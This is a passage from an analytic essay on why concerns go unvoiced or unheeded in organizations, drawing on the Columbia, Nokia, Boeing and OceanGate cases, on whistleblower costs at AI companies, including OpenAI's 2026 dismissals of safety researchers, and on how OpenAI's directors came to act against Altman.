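- Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team analysing the damage, emailed his own engineering manager. "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" he wrote.

Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department, which began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, then tried to find out who wanted the pictures. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for them, and they said no. She did not ask the engineers analysing the damage. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it.

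The engineers took the cancellation as a refusal of their own request, though Ham has said she did not know they had made one. A contractor's manager had told Rocha's co-leader that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", which the engineers could not prove without the pictures. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day he turned down an offer to pursue the pictures by another route because he thought the managers had made up their minds. His team considered including a slide about the pictures in its briefing but dropped it.

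The engineers also softened their own findings. Their modelling tool had predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted this partly because the tool usually overestimated damage, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris used to calibrate it. Ham's team heard that the strike posed no danger to the flight, but there was little discussion of the assumptions behind this. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

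Ham had told her team on 21 January that there was "not much we can do about it", a belief that made it seem pointless to find out whether the shuttle was damaged. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough.

### Nokia: fear at two levels of management

Nokia led the world in mobile phones when Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, but within a few years it had lost the smartphone market. Vuori and Huy (2016), in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, studied the company from 2005 to 2010. Top managers, who feared competitors and shareholders, pressed for faster results without explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers, who feared their superiors and colleagues, kept bad news about the company's software to themselves, which left top managers too optimistic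 about what Nokia could build.

Here, people mostly did not report the bad news upwards. Top and middle managers' fears also made each other worse. Top managers believed the software was nearly ready, so they kept demanding it, and middle managers facing those demands never felt safe correcting that belief.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Who Killed Nokia?*, which draws on 76 interviews, rejects the usual explanations of poor technology, complacency and failure to see the iPhone coming. That may go too far, since Apple and Google had software strengths that frank meetings alone would not have given Nokia. People looking back on a failure may also prefer to say they were afraid than that they were wrong.

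A later study by Vuori and Huy, based on 120 interviews, covers Nokia's recovery. According to *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), the board set new rules for discussions with top managers, asked for many options instead of one plan, and steered managers towards data that conflicted with their instincts.

### Boeing: doubts about the reporting system

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published it in February 2024. The expert panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents.

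The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had systems for reporting concerns, but employees doubted that these would protect them from retaliation and were confused by frequent changes in procedure. Some Boeing employees check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf, and the company had reorganized their unit to shield them from pressure. The panel thought the change was an improvement but said managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

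The panel described a climate, so it couldn't say how many concerns had gone unreported. At least one employee did speak up. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, told Congress in 2019 that he had urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production in June 2018 because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing did not pause it. He wrote to the chief executive after the first crash, and to the board in February 2019, a few weeks before the second, but production continued.

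### OceanGate: a warning to the person it concerned

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded, killing all five people on board, including Stockton Rush, the company's founder and chief executive.

In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company a written report listing safety problems with its submersible, Titan. Chief executive Stockton Rush met him about it the next day, and the company dismissed him. Lochridge then complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower complaints. OceanGate sued him, and he sued back. They settled late that year, and he dropped the complaint. People in the submersible industry also urged Rush to have Titan independently certified,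 and he refused.

The US Coast Guard's 2025 report on the Titan disaster says that OceanGate used firings, and the threat of them, to discourage people from raising safety concerns. It calls the lack of a timely investigation of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity for the government to step in, and suggests that earlier action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic trips.

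Of the four cases, this one is the closest to a leadership concern, because Lochridge was complaining about the judgement of Rush, the man he had to persuade. Rush heard the complaint at once, so there was almost no delay inside the company. The delay that mattered came afterwards, during the months when the complaint was with an agency that was slow to act.

### When speaking up is not enough

Concerns that go unspoken need a different remedy from concerns that are ignored. Nokia's middle managers stayed silent, and a safer climate might have led them to speak. Lochridge and Pierson spoke plainly to people with the power to act, as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch, so encouraging them to speak up would have changed nothing. Both problems occurred in the Columbia case, where engineers spoke up, believed they had been refused, and then fell silent.

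Aviation offers the best evidence on how often each occurs, because cockpit recorders capture what crews say. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They marked every remark in which a crew member raised a hazard and coded how the others responded, from outright disagreement to immediate action. Crew members raised a hazard in all but two accidents, and these remarks made up about 14% of what the crew said.

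In 82 accidents, the people who heard the warnings always responded well, but the accident still happened, sometimes because the warning came too late or nobody could fix the fault. In 33 accidents, the listeners responded badly more than once. On one cargo flight, for example, the flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was too slow while the captain was busy looking for a light that marked the runway. The plane stalled and crashed.

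Crews listened less to junior members than to captains. Where crews listened poorly, people, especially junior members, also raised fewer hazards. Ignoring a warning can therefore lead people to stay silent later, as it did with the Columbia engineers.

Pilots have a powerful motive to speak up because their own lives are at risk. Someone who doubts a chief executive's honesty has a weaker motive and much more time to hesitate, so silence is probably far more common in companies than in aircraft about to crash. The part of the finding more likely to apply to companies is that people with authority can hear a warning and not act on it.

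*Safety listening in high-risk situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) distinguishes listeners who act on a warning or try to make sense of it from those who dismiss it or respond only superficially. Superficial responses are harder to spot than dismissals because they can be polite, as when a director thanks an engineer, promises to look into the matter and never mentions it again. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a study of 412 flight-deck incidents, found that good listening helped crews regain an accurate picture of their situation, which was linked to less severe outcomes. However, crews that listen well may also fly well, so listening may not fully explain the better outcomes.

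### What inquiries into disasters leave out

Investigators look for ignored warnings after something has gone wrong, and they usually find some. Mistaken warnings are rarely investigated, so warnings can seem more reliable than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 projects are heading for disaster, and that somebody gives a serious warning in 90% of those 50 and in 40% of the rest. Then 425 projects get a serious warning, and only 45 of them are heading for disaster.

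| | Someone warned | Nobody warned |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for disaster | 45 | 5 |
| Sound | 380 | 570 |

Only 45 of the 425 warnings, or 11%, would have preceded a disaster, so stopping every project that drew a warning would have halted 380 sound ones. Investigators looking back at the 50 disasters would find an ignored warning behind 45 of them, and might conclude that managers should have stopped those projects.

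An 11% chance of disaster is still a good reason to check. If a check is sure to reveal the problem in time, it is worth doing whenever the loss from checking is less than 11% of the loss from the disaster. By this standard, Columbia's managers made a serious mistake even judged without hindsight, since the pictures would have required some manoeuvring and a pause in the science experiments. Similarly, a board that hears a doubt about its chief executive can ask for documents or speak to a few witnesses long before it considers dismissal.

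Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In the email asking for pictures, Rocha wrote that the answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". Investigators traced the two 737 MAX crashes mainly to flight-control software that reacted to a faulty sensor, not to the tired workers Pierson had described. The hull Lochridge had criticized later cracked, and OceanGate scrapped it. The hull that imploded was its replacement. His complaint that the company did not test its vessels properly still applied, but Rush could point to successful trips to the Titanic in 2021 and 2022 as proof that the critics were wrong.

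The same selection leaves out cases where speaking up worked. Noort and colleagues had no recordings of normal flights or close calls, because airlines guard them. If a co-pilot's warning made the captain pull up in time, the flight was not in their data, so speaking up probably prevents more accidents than their transcripts suggest. Doubts about leaders leave even fewer records, because a director who quietly looks into a complaint and finds an innocent explanation has good reason to keep the matter private, as does the person who complained.

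## What speaking up costs in AI companies

Little is known about complaints that end quietly, but people who lose money or a job over one often talk about it afterwards. Their accounts show what makes up the personal cost, which the earlier example assumed to be 8 or 15. People who speak up at an AI company can lose their shares, their job and their reputation for keeping secrets, and they can be bound by contracts they signed years before.

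### Shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), which usually vests, or becomes theirs, in instalments over several years. Anyone who resigns or is fired normally loses the unvested part, as Coxon did. Staff usually keep the vested part, but its value depends on how the company does. If an engineer with $4 million of vested shares reveals something about the chief executive that cuts the company's value by 10%, the engineer loses $400,000 even if no one retaliates, and colleagues with similar holdings lose as much.

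*Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines American companies accused of misstating their accounts. During the years of alleged misreporting, these companies granted more stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, to staff below the top executives. Those that granted the most were also more likely to avoid accusations from whistleblowers.

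This fits the idea that equity keeps employees quiet, though it doesn't prove that managers grant it for that purpose. A company with inflated profits may just be hiring fast and paying generously, and staff with many options may believe in the company too much to suspect it. Equity is a standard part of pay at AI companies, so a large grant isn't evidence of a bad motive, but it can still deter people from speaking up.

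Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret, according to reporting that month by Kelsey Piper of Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring without signing, said the equity he had put at risk made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, including one Altman had signed. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from their non-disparagement promises unless the company had made a matching promise.

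The threat could deter criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee with $2 million at stake who thinks a single critical post carries a 5% chance of losing it faces an expected loss of $100,000. The rule against mentioning the agreement also kept people from learning how many others had signed, which can easily lead to pluralistic ignorance. Outsiders who noticed that former staff rarely criticized OpenAI could not tell whether they were content or bound by the agreement.

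Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, used a milder version of the clause for years, probably because lawyers treat such clauses as standard. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, wrote in July 2024 that the company had routinely put promises not to criticize it into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had begun removing the terms in June, after the OpenAI story broke, and McCandlish said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

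### Secrecy agreements

A promise not to criticize differs from a confidentiality agreement, which covers a company's secrets and usually still applies after the employee leaves. These agreements can keep people from talking about much more than model designs.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr tested whether secrecy agreements keep workers from sharing negative information about their employers. They compared Glassdoor reviews from before and after new laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. Workers shared more negative information once the laws took effect, so the agreements had been holding some of it back. But a Glassdoor review is anonymous and takes ten minutes, so the study is weaker evidence about an engineer whose complaint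 would identify its author to anyone who had been in the meeting it described.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. All the signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer also noted that the group accused the company of recklessness but offered few details.

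Secrecy agreements make vague accusations more likely, because the details that would let a director check an accusation may be confidential. A cautious person will therefore say in public that "the company cuts corners" rather than that "the chief executive told the board on 3 March that the test was complete, and it wasn't." Readers may take the vagueness as a sign that there is little evidence.

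That summer, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, as the Whistleblowers Blog reported. Five senators then asked the company about its safety promises. In their letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices.

### How often employers retaliate

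Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the federal survey described earlier, just over a third of the people known to have made a report said they had faced reprisals or threats, and few of them had lost their jobs. Among the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, 82% of the employees named as whistleblowers said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (Rothschild and Miethe, 1999) found that 69% of the whistleblowers studied had lost their jobs or had to retire.

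Much of the gap probably comes from who gets counted. Suppose 1,000 people raise a serious concern and 50 of them lose their jobs. If half of those 50 go public, but only 2% of the other 950 do, the public will hear of 25 people who lost their jobs and 19 who didn't. The dismissal rate would then appear to be 57%, when it is really 5%. Staff judge the risk mostly from public cases, so they may overestimate it. But reporting a chief executive is more like the corporate fraud cases than an ordinary complaint in a government office, so 5% would be too low for those reports.

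*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and concluded that whistleblowers' circumstances at work were probably the best predictor of retaliation. This works against anyone whose complaint is about the person at the top, who shapes those circumstances.

People who lose a job at a leading AI company can usually find another. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team working on the control of future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and all of them worry about leaks. A researcher whose last employer cites "mishandling sensitive information" may find it harder to get hired than one who quarrelled with a manager. The researcher also loses access to the models, and so the chance to work on their safety.

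### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for two outside groups that OpenAI let examine its records of the incident for six days: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three researchers say Wang, a programme manager, coined "pacing", the term for slowing AI development that gave the July open letter its title.

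On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, and had disappearing messages turned on.

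OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. It said they had mishandled sensitive information. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to the company's safety committees and said on X what reasons OpenAI had given them:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety groups, which implied a leak | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
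| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Looked at an executive's email | OpenAI had granted the access for recruiting, and IT had not acted on a request to remove it |

Korbak said that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The three fired employees also denied telling The Information about Astra. They had campaigned inside the company to keep AI systems' reasoning visible and open to outside scrutiny, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in their letter they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and that they feared it would use the dismissals to end its work with METR.

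OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

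Both accounts are plausible. OpenAI had reason to worry about secrets, because weeks earlier the authorities had arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages also prevent an employer from checking what an employee told an outsider. But many people use them for privacy, and using them is not evidence of what the messages contained. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in question concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, that information may have had little to do with any safety incident.

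The main evidence on the researchers' side is that the explanations for the dismissals do not match. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed for how he dealt with METR, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR. The company's general reference to repeated violations is a problem partly because it would fit both accounts.

Both sides could also be partly right. The three may have broken a rule that others broke too, and the company may have enforced it against people it found troublesome. The best test would compare the three with staff who handled information the same way but had never pressed for outside scrutiny. If OpenAI had merely warned those staff, its stated reason would be true but incomplete. Only OpenAI has the records for that comparison.

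On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent Altman 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The law probably did not protect the three if they had gone only to private groups.

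The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security incidents, and the lawmakers complained that its 31 August reply omitted these warnings. If the report is right, OpenAI staff were still willing to take concerns to executives earlier in 2026, and the delay came from the executives' response.

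### An earlier dismissal

The October dismissals resembled an earlier case in April 2024, when OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman five months before the firings. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

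Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier given directors a memo criticizing the company's security, and that OpenAI told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of the memo. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses this account, which comes from Aschenbrenner alone. If it is accurate, the case is closer to a leadership concern than the October ones, since he had bypassed the executives and taken a doubt about the company's safety practice to the board. An employee who heard the story would learn that telling a director can turn a minor offence into a dismissal.

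### Why onlookers fall silent whoever is right

A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they saw someone punished for speaking up, or believe they did. An OpenAI engineer who heard about the dismissals on 1 October could not read the Signal chats or the security team's findings, and so could only guess how likely it was that the three had been fired for speaking up, and act on that guess.

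The earlier example shows how much the guess matters. Telling an independent director was worth 20 if the concern was right and cost 8, so the engineer needed to be 40% sure. Suppose now that 4 of the 8 was the strain and awkwardness of complaining, and the other 4 was a 2% chance of a dismissal that would cost the engineer 200. Suppose also that the chance is 10% at a company that punishes people for speaking up. The certainty the engineer needs then depends on how far the engineer believes the dismissed researchers:

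| Belief that the company punished them for speaking | Chance of dismissal | Total cost | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 8 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 4% | 12 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 6% | 16 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 10% | 24 | Stays silent even when certain |

Suppose an engineer thinks the company is probably telling the truth and gives the researchers' account only a 25% chance. That engineer still needs to be 1.5 times as sure of a concern before raising it as someone who fully believes the company. This can harm the company even if it is entirely in the right. The numbers are invented, but any belief above zero in the researchers' account raises the confidence an engineer needs to speak up.

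Even an engineer who fully believes OpenAI may become more careful, because "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" doesn't specify which act was the violation. It might have been the disappearing messages, the subject of the chats or the choice of Greenblatt as a contact. Staff who don't know what is forbidden will avoid anything that might be, and may stop talking to outside evaluators whose questions they are supposed to answer. That would also hurt the company, which says it wants those evaluators.

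It is uncertain how much of this happened at OpenAI. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they are an interested party. Fortune (2024) reported that Kokotajlo had already described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about AI risks at OpenAI that year. Directors could learn more from a confidential survey run by someone outside the company, though an employee who has just heard about colleagues unlocking their phones may not trust one.

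### How a company could limit the damage

The easiest remedy is for the company to give each person it dismisses a written statement of reasons, which should name the rule, the act and the date. The person can then contest the statement or publish it. If the violation was serious, publishing it would hurt the person more than the company, and colleagues would learn which conduct to avoid. If written reasons lowered the engineer's estimate of the chance of punishment from 50% to 10%, the certainty the engineer needs before speaking up would fall from 0.8 to 0.48.

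Publishing the evidence for a dismissal can reveal the secret that the rule protects, expose the company to a lawsuit and embarrass the person it dismissed. These are good reasons not to publish it, but they don't explain why Korbak would get nothing in writing.

When a company can't publish its evidence for a dismissal, an outside reviewer who does not answer to the chief executive can read it and report whether it supports the stated reason. This review works best before the dismissal, and it could be automatic for anyone who has raised a safety concern in, say, the past year. The reviewer would ask whether the company would have dismissed an employee who did the same thing but had never raised a concern. If so, the dismissal could stand, so staff who expect to lose their jobs could not protect themselves simply by raising a concern.

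The reviewer has to be independent and look independent. One of Detert and Treviño's interviewees asked who paid the ombudsman's salary, and would ask the same about a law firm hired by the chief executive. At OpenAI, the natural client for a review would be a committee of independent directors, and the three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among others. A review could find against the company, which would confirm the staff's fears in the short run. If the directors then reinstated the employee and penalized the manager, staff would have better evidence that speaking up is safe than any policy could give them.

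OpenAI could also have set out in advance what its staff may tell outside evaluators, on which apps, and who approves it. The three researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, which suggests he was using his own judgement about what he could share. No study has tested any of these measures at an AI company, so the case for them depends on the reasoning above.

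### Leaving first and speaking afterwards

Many people at AI companies speak publicly only when they leave, because by then they can no longer lose the job and have usually given up their unvested shares. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in one week of February 2026, some of them with public warnings. One wrote an opinion article for the New York Times, and another was Sharma, whose resignation from Anthropic preceded Coxon's.

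Employees who say nothing in public before leaving may have already objected inside the company. When Leike resigned, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). Raising his disagreements internally had not worked, so he escalated by resigning. Kokotajlo's concerns about OpenAI's culture began before the board removed Altman in November 2023, and he left the following spring.

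The organization still loses a lot when people leave before speaking up. They can no longer see new test results, so their evidence becomes dated, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say about the old results. Their colleagues lose someone to compare notes with. The directors may lose their best witness just as they begin to ask questions, and a former employee has no duty to answer.

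Departures can also make the remaining staff less likely to speak up. In the imaginary company whose 100 staff had speaking thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone eventually spoke up. If the person with a threshold of 0 resigns, nobody does, because the other 99 are all waiting for someone else to speak first. The first people to leave over a safety dispute are likely to be those most willing to argue about it. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months leading up to August 2024. Murati, who had often settled arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, left soon afterwards.

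A resignation can also prompt others to speak, as Coxon's did at Anthropic, and former staff can act together from outside. In 2025, Fortune reported, several former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, asked a court to hear their objections to the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control and signed an open letter against it. Because they had left, they could tell the court what leaders had promised when they joined, but not what those leaders were telling the board at the time.

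## How OpenAI's directors came to act on doubts about their chief executive

A board of directors is supposed to check the chief executive, but it learns about the company mostly from agendas, papers and proposals that managers prepare, and managers also influence who joins the board. Directors are therefore likely to have doubts about the chief executive later than the people who work with him or her every day, and they have their own reasons to keep quiet.

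### What directors do in their meetings

Outsiders rarely see board minutes, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on a year of them from each of eleven Israeli companies wholly or partly owned by the government. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Boards partly or completely disagreed with the chief executive in only 2.5% of votes (the abstract gives 3.3%). Managers offered directors a single option on 99% of issues, and directors asked for more information on 8%.

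The chief executive sat in on almost every board meeting, so a director who had doubts about him had to raise them in front of him or on other occasions, which the minutes do not record.

Directors who agree with a chief executive are not always withholding doubts, because a chief executive who knows what they will refuse may never propose it. In 63% of the meetings, directors voted against the chief executive, asked for more information or took some initiative of their own. Some boards evidently act on their doubts in private, since at least two forced their chief executive out and nobody could have learned this from public sources.

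Individual directors' objections can be studied in China, where the market regulator has required companies since 2004 to publish the names and reasons of directors who object to a proposal. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected the cases up to 2012. Independent directors voted against or abstained on 859 proposals, at about 0.6% of all board meetings. In about 70% of these cases only one independent director objected, and 92% of the proposals passed anyway.

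Companies reappointed 44.6% of the directors who had objected, compared with 55.6% of those who had not. Directors could serve only two terms, and those in their first, who could still be reappointed, objected less often than those in their second. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as a shared university or employer, also objected less often. These comparisons are between directors voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies cannot explain the results.

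Boards punished their own directors for objecting, but other companies later rewarded those directors with more seats. Chinese boards may value consensus more than Western ones do, but open disagreement was rare in the Israeli board minutes too. Fear can also push directors to speak. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* reports that independent directors in China voted against management more often after a regulator had penalized another director in their network for negligence.

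Directors can also misjudge one another's views. For *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence* (2005), Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies, more than 200 of them according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was doing badly, its outside directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries about its strategy. They were then less likely to raise those worries in meetings, and the board was less likely to change course. Directors made this mistake most often where they had few friends on the board and came from different backgrounds.

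The Chinese data suggest that friendship among outside directors helps them find out what the others think, while friendship with the chief executive discourages objections. The second effect could explain why people often blame friendship for timid boards.

The economist Nadya Malenko cites a 1989 survey in which 49% of directors felt inhibited about taking a minority stand, partly because they did not want to seem incompetent or uninformed to their peers. Doubts about a chief executive's honesty are probably harder to raise than doubts about strategy, because the whole board can see falling sales, while each director may have seen a different incident that seemed odd.

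### Doubts in separate places

The order of events at OpenAI is known mainly from sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever gave a deposition in October 2025 and appeared in court in May 2026, when the jury also watched recorded testimony from Toner, Murati and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who dismissed Altman. All four had played a part in the dispute and were recalling events from two or more years earlier. The main source for some of the earlier events is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation in the New Yorker, published in April 2026. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the internal documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

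Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, and kept private notes for years on Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to the New Yorker, one entry concerns a $1 billion investment OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that rival instead. Altman agreed to protect this promise in the Microsoft deal. Amodei then found a clause that let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed, and Amodei had to read it aloud. Altman has said he does not remember this.

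Tech Brew reported that Amodei concluded "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". In 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic. He had tried to persuade Altman directly before leaving, much as Leike did four years later. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival and has an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but he wrote the notes before he had a competing company to promote.

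McCauley joined the board in 2018. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit structure meant to resist pressure from investors. That structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The Daily Journal reported that Toner testified she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things".

The New Yorker reports that at a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, which let users adapt the model to particular tasks and run it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT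 there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

Toner found out about the approvals only because she asked for the documents. They did not prove that Altman had lied, because his staff could have misinformed him about the approvals. But she and McCauley were now learning things he had not told them.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Leike emailed the directors that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that they should increase their scrutiny. She later testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders.

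Sutskever must have begun to consider Altman's removal by about the time of Toner's check. Two directors on the small board doubted Altman, yet nearly a year passed before they acted together. Sutskever said he had spoken to Toner "not too frequently" in 2023, and that he had also spoken to McCauley infrequently. Westphal and Bednar would expect directors in these conditions to underestimate how many colleagues agree with them. According to the New Yorker, McCauley and Toner later took Sutskever's memos as confirmation of what they already believed.

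### Waiting for the votes

Sutskever gave a more practical reason for the delay. He agreed in his deposition that he had been waiting until board dynamics allowed the directors to replace Altman, which he said required a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became possible only after several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. He objected to the lawyer's word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible before then.

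An example with invented numbers shows how much departures from a board can matter. Suppose that Sutskever will vote to dismiss, Altman and Brockman will vote against, and each of the three independent directors has a 70% chance of agreeing with Sutskever. A majority on a board of six takes four votes, so all three must agree, which has a 0.7³, or 34%, chance of happening. If the board also had three directors who were friendly to Altman, each with only a 10% chance of agreeing with Sutskever, a majority would take five votes. Four of these six directors would then have to agree with him, and the chance would fall to 11%.

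The example assumes that directors decide independently. Three people who see the same evidence and discuss it will tend to agree, which would bring the chance on the small board closer to 70%.

In these terms, Sutskever's silence came more from a sense of futility than from fear, though he was also afraid. Before the departures, approaching a director who was friendly with Altman would probably have failed and could have alerted him. Waiting made sense as long as the board might change, but Sutskever did not say he had any influence over who left. If no directors had left, he might have kept waiting until he resigned.

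He could have discussed his concerns with Toner or McCauley earlier without proposing a dismissal. Each would have had another person's evidence months sooner, regardless of how many directors would have voted for removal. The risk was that neither side knew the other's views.

In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. That autumn he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, although he would need her vote to remove Altman. He testified that at one point he had supported the idea of her leaving. It is unclear from his testimony whether he simply disapproved of the article or wanted to avoid arousing suspicion.

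*Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that, by Toner's account, a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman was when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns. For some weeks afterward, Sutskever and the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, met without the other executives on the board.

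### What the memo contained

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thought D'Angelo, a founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, was most likely the one who asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever got most or all of them from Murati. He wrote at the start of the memo that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and he told the lawyers he had thought dismissing Altman was appropriate.

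Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he wrote a similar one about Brockman. The New Yorker reports that the material included images taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. A director who received the memos recalled that Sutskever "was terrified".

Accounts of his preparation differ. Reuters reported that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, while Bloomberg Government wrote that he had been "thinking about concerns" for about a year. In the deposition, he said he had been considering removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. Because the deposition records his own words, he probably spent the year considering removal and a much shorter time compiling evidence. That would mean he spent most of the year waiting rather than investigating.

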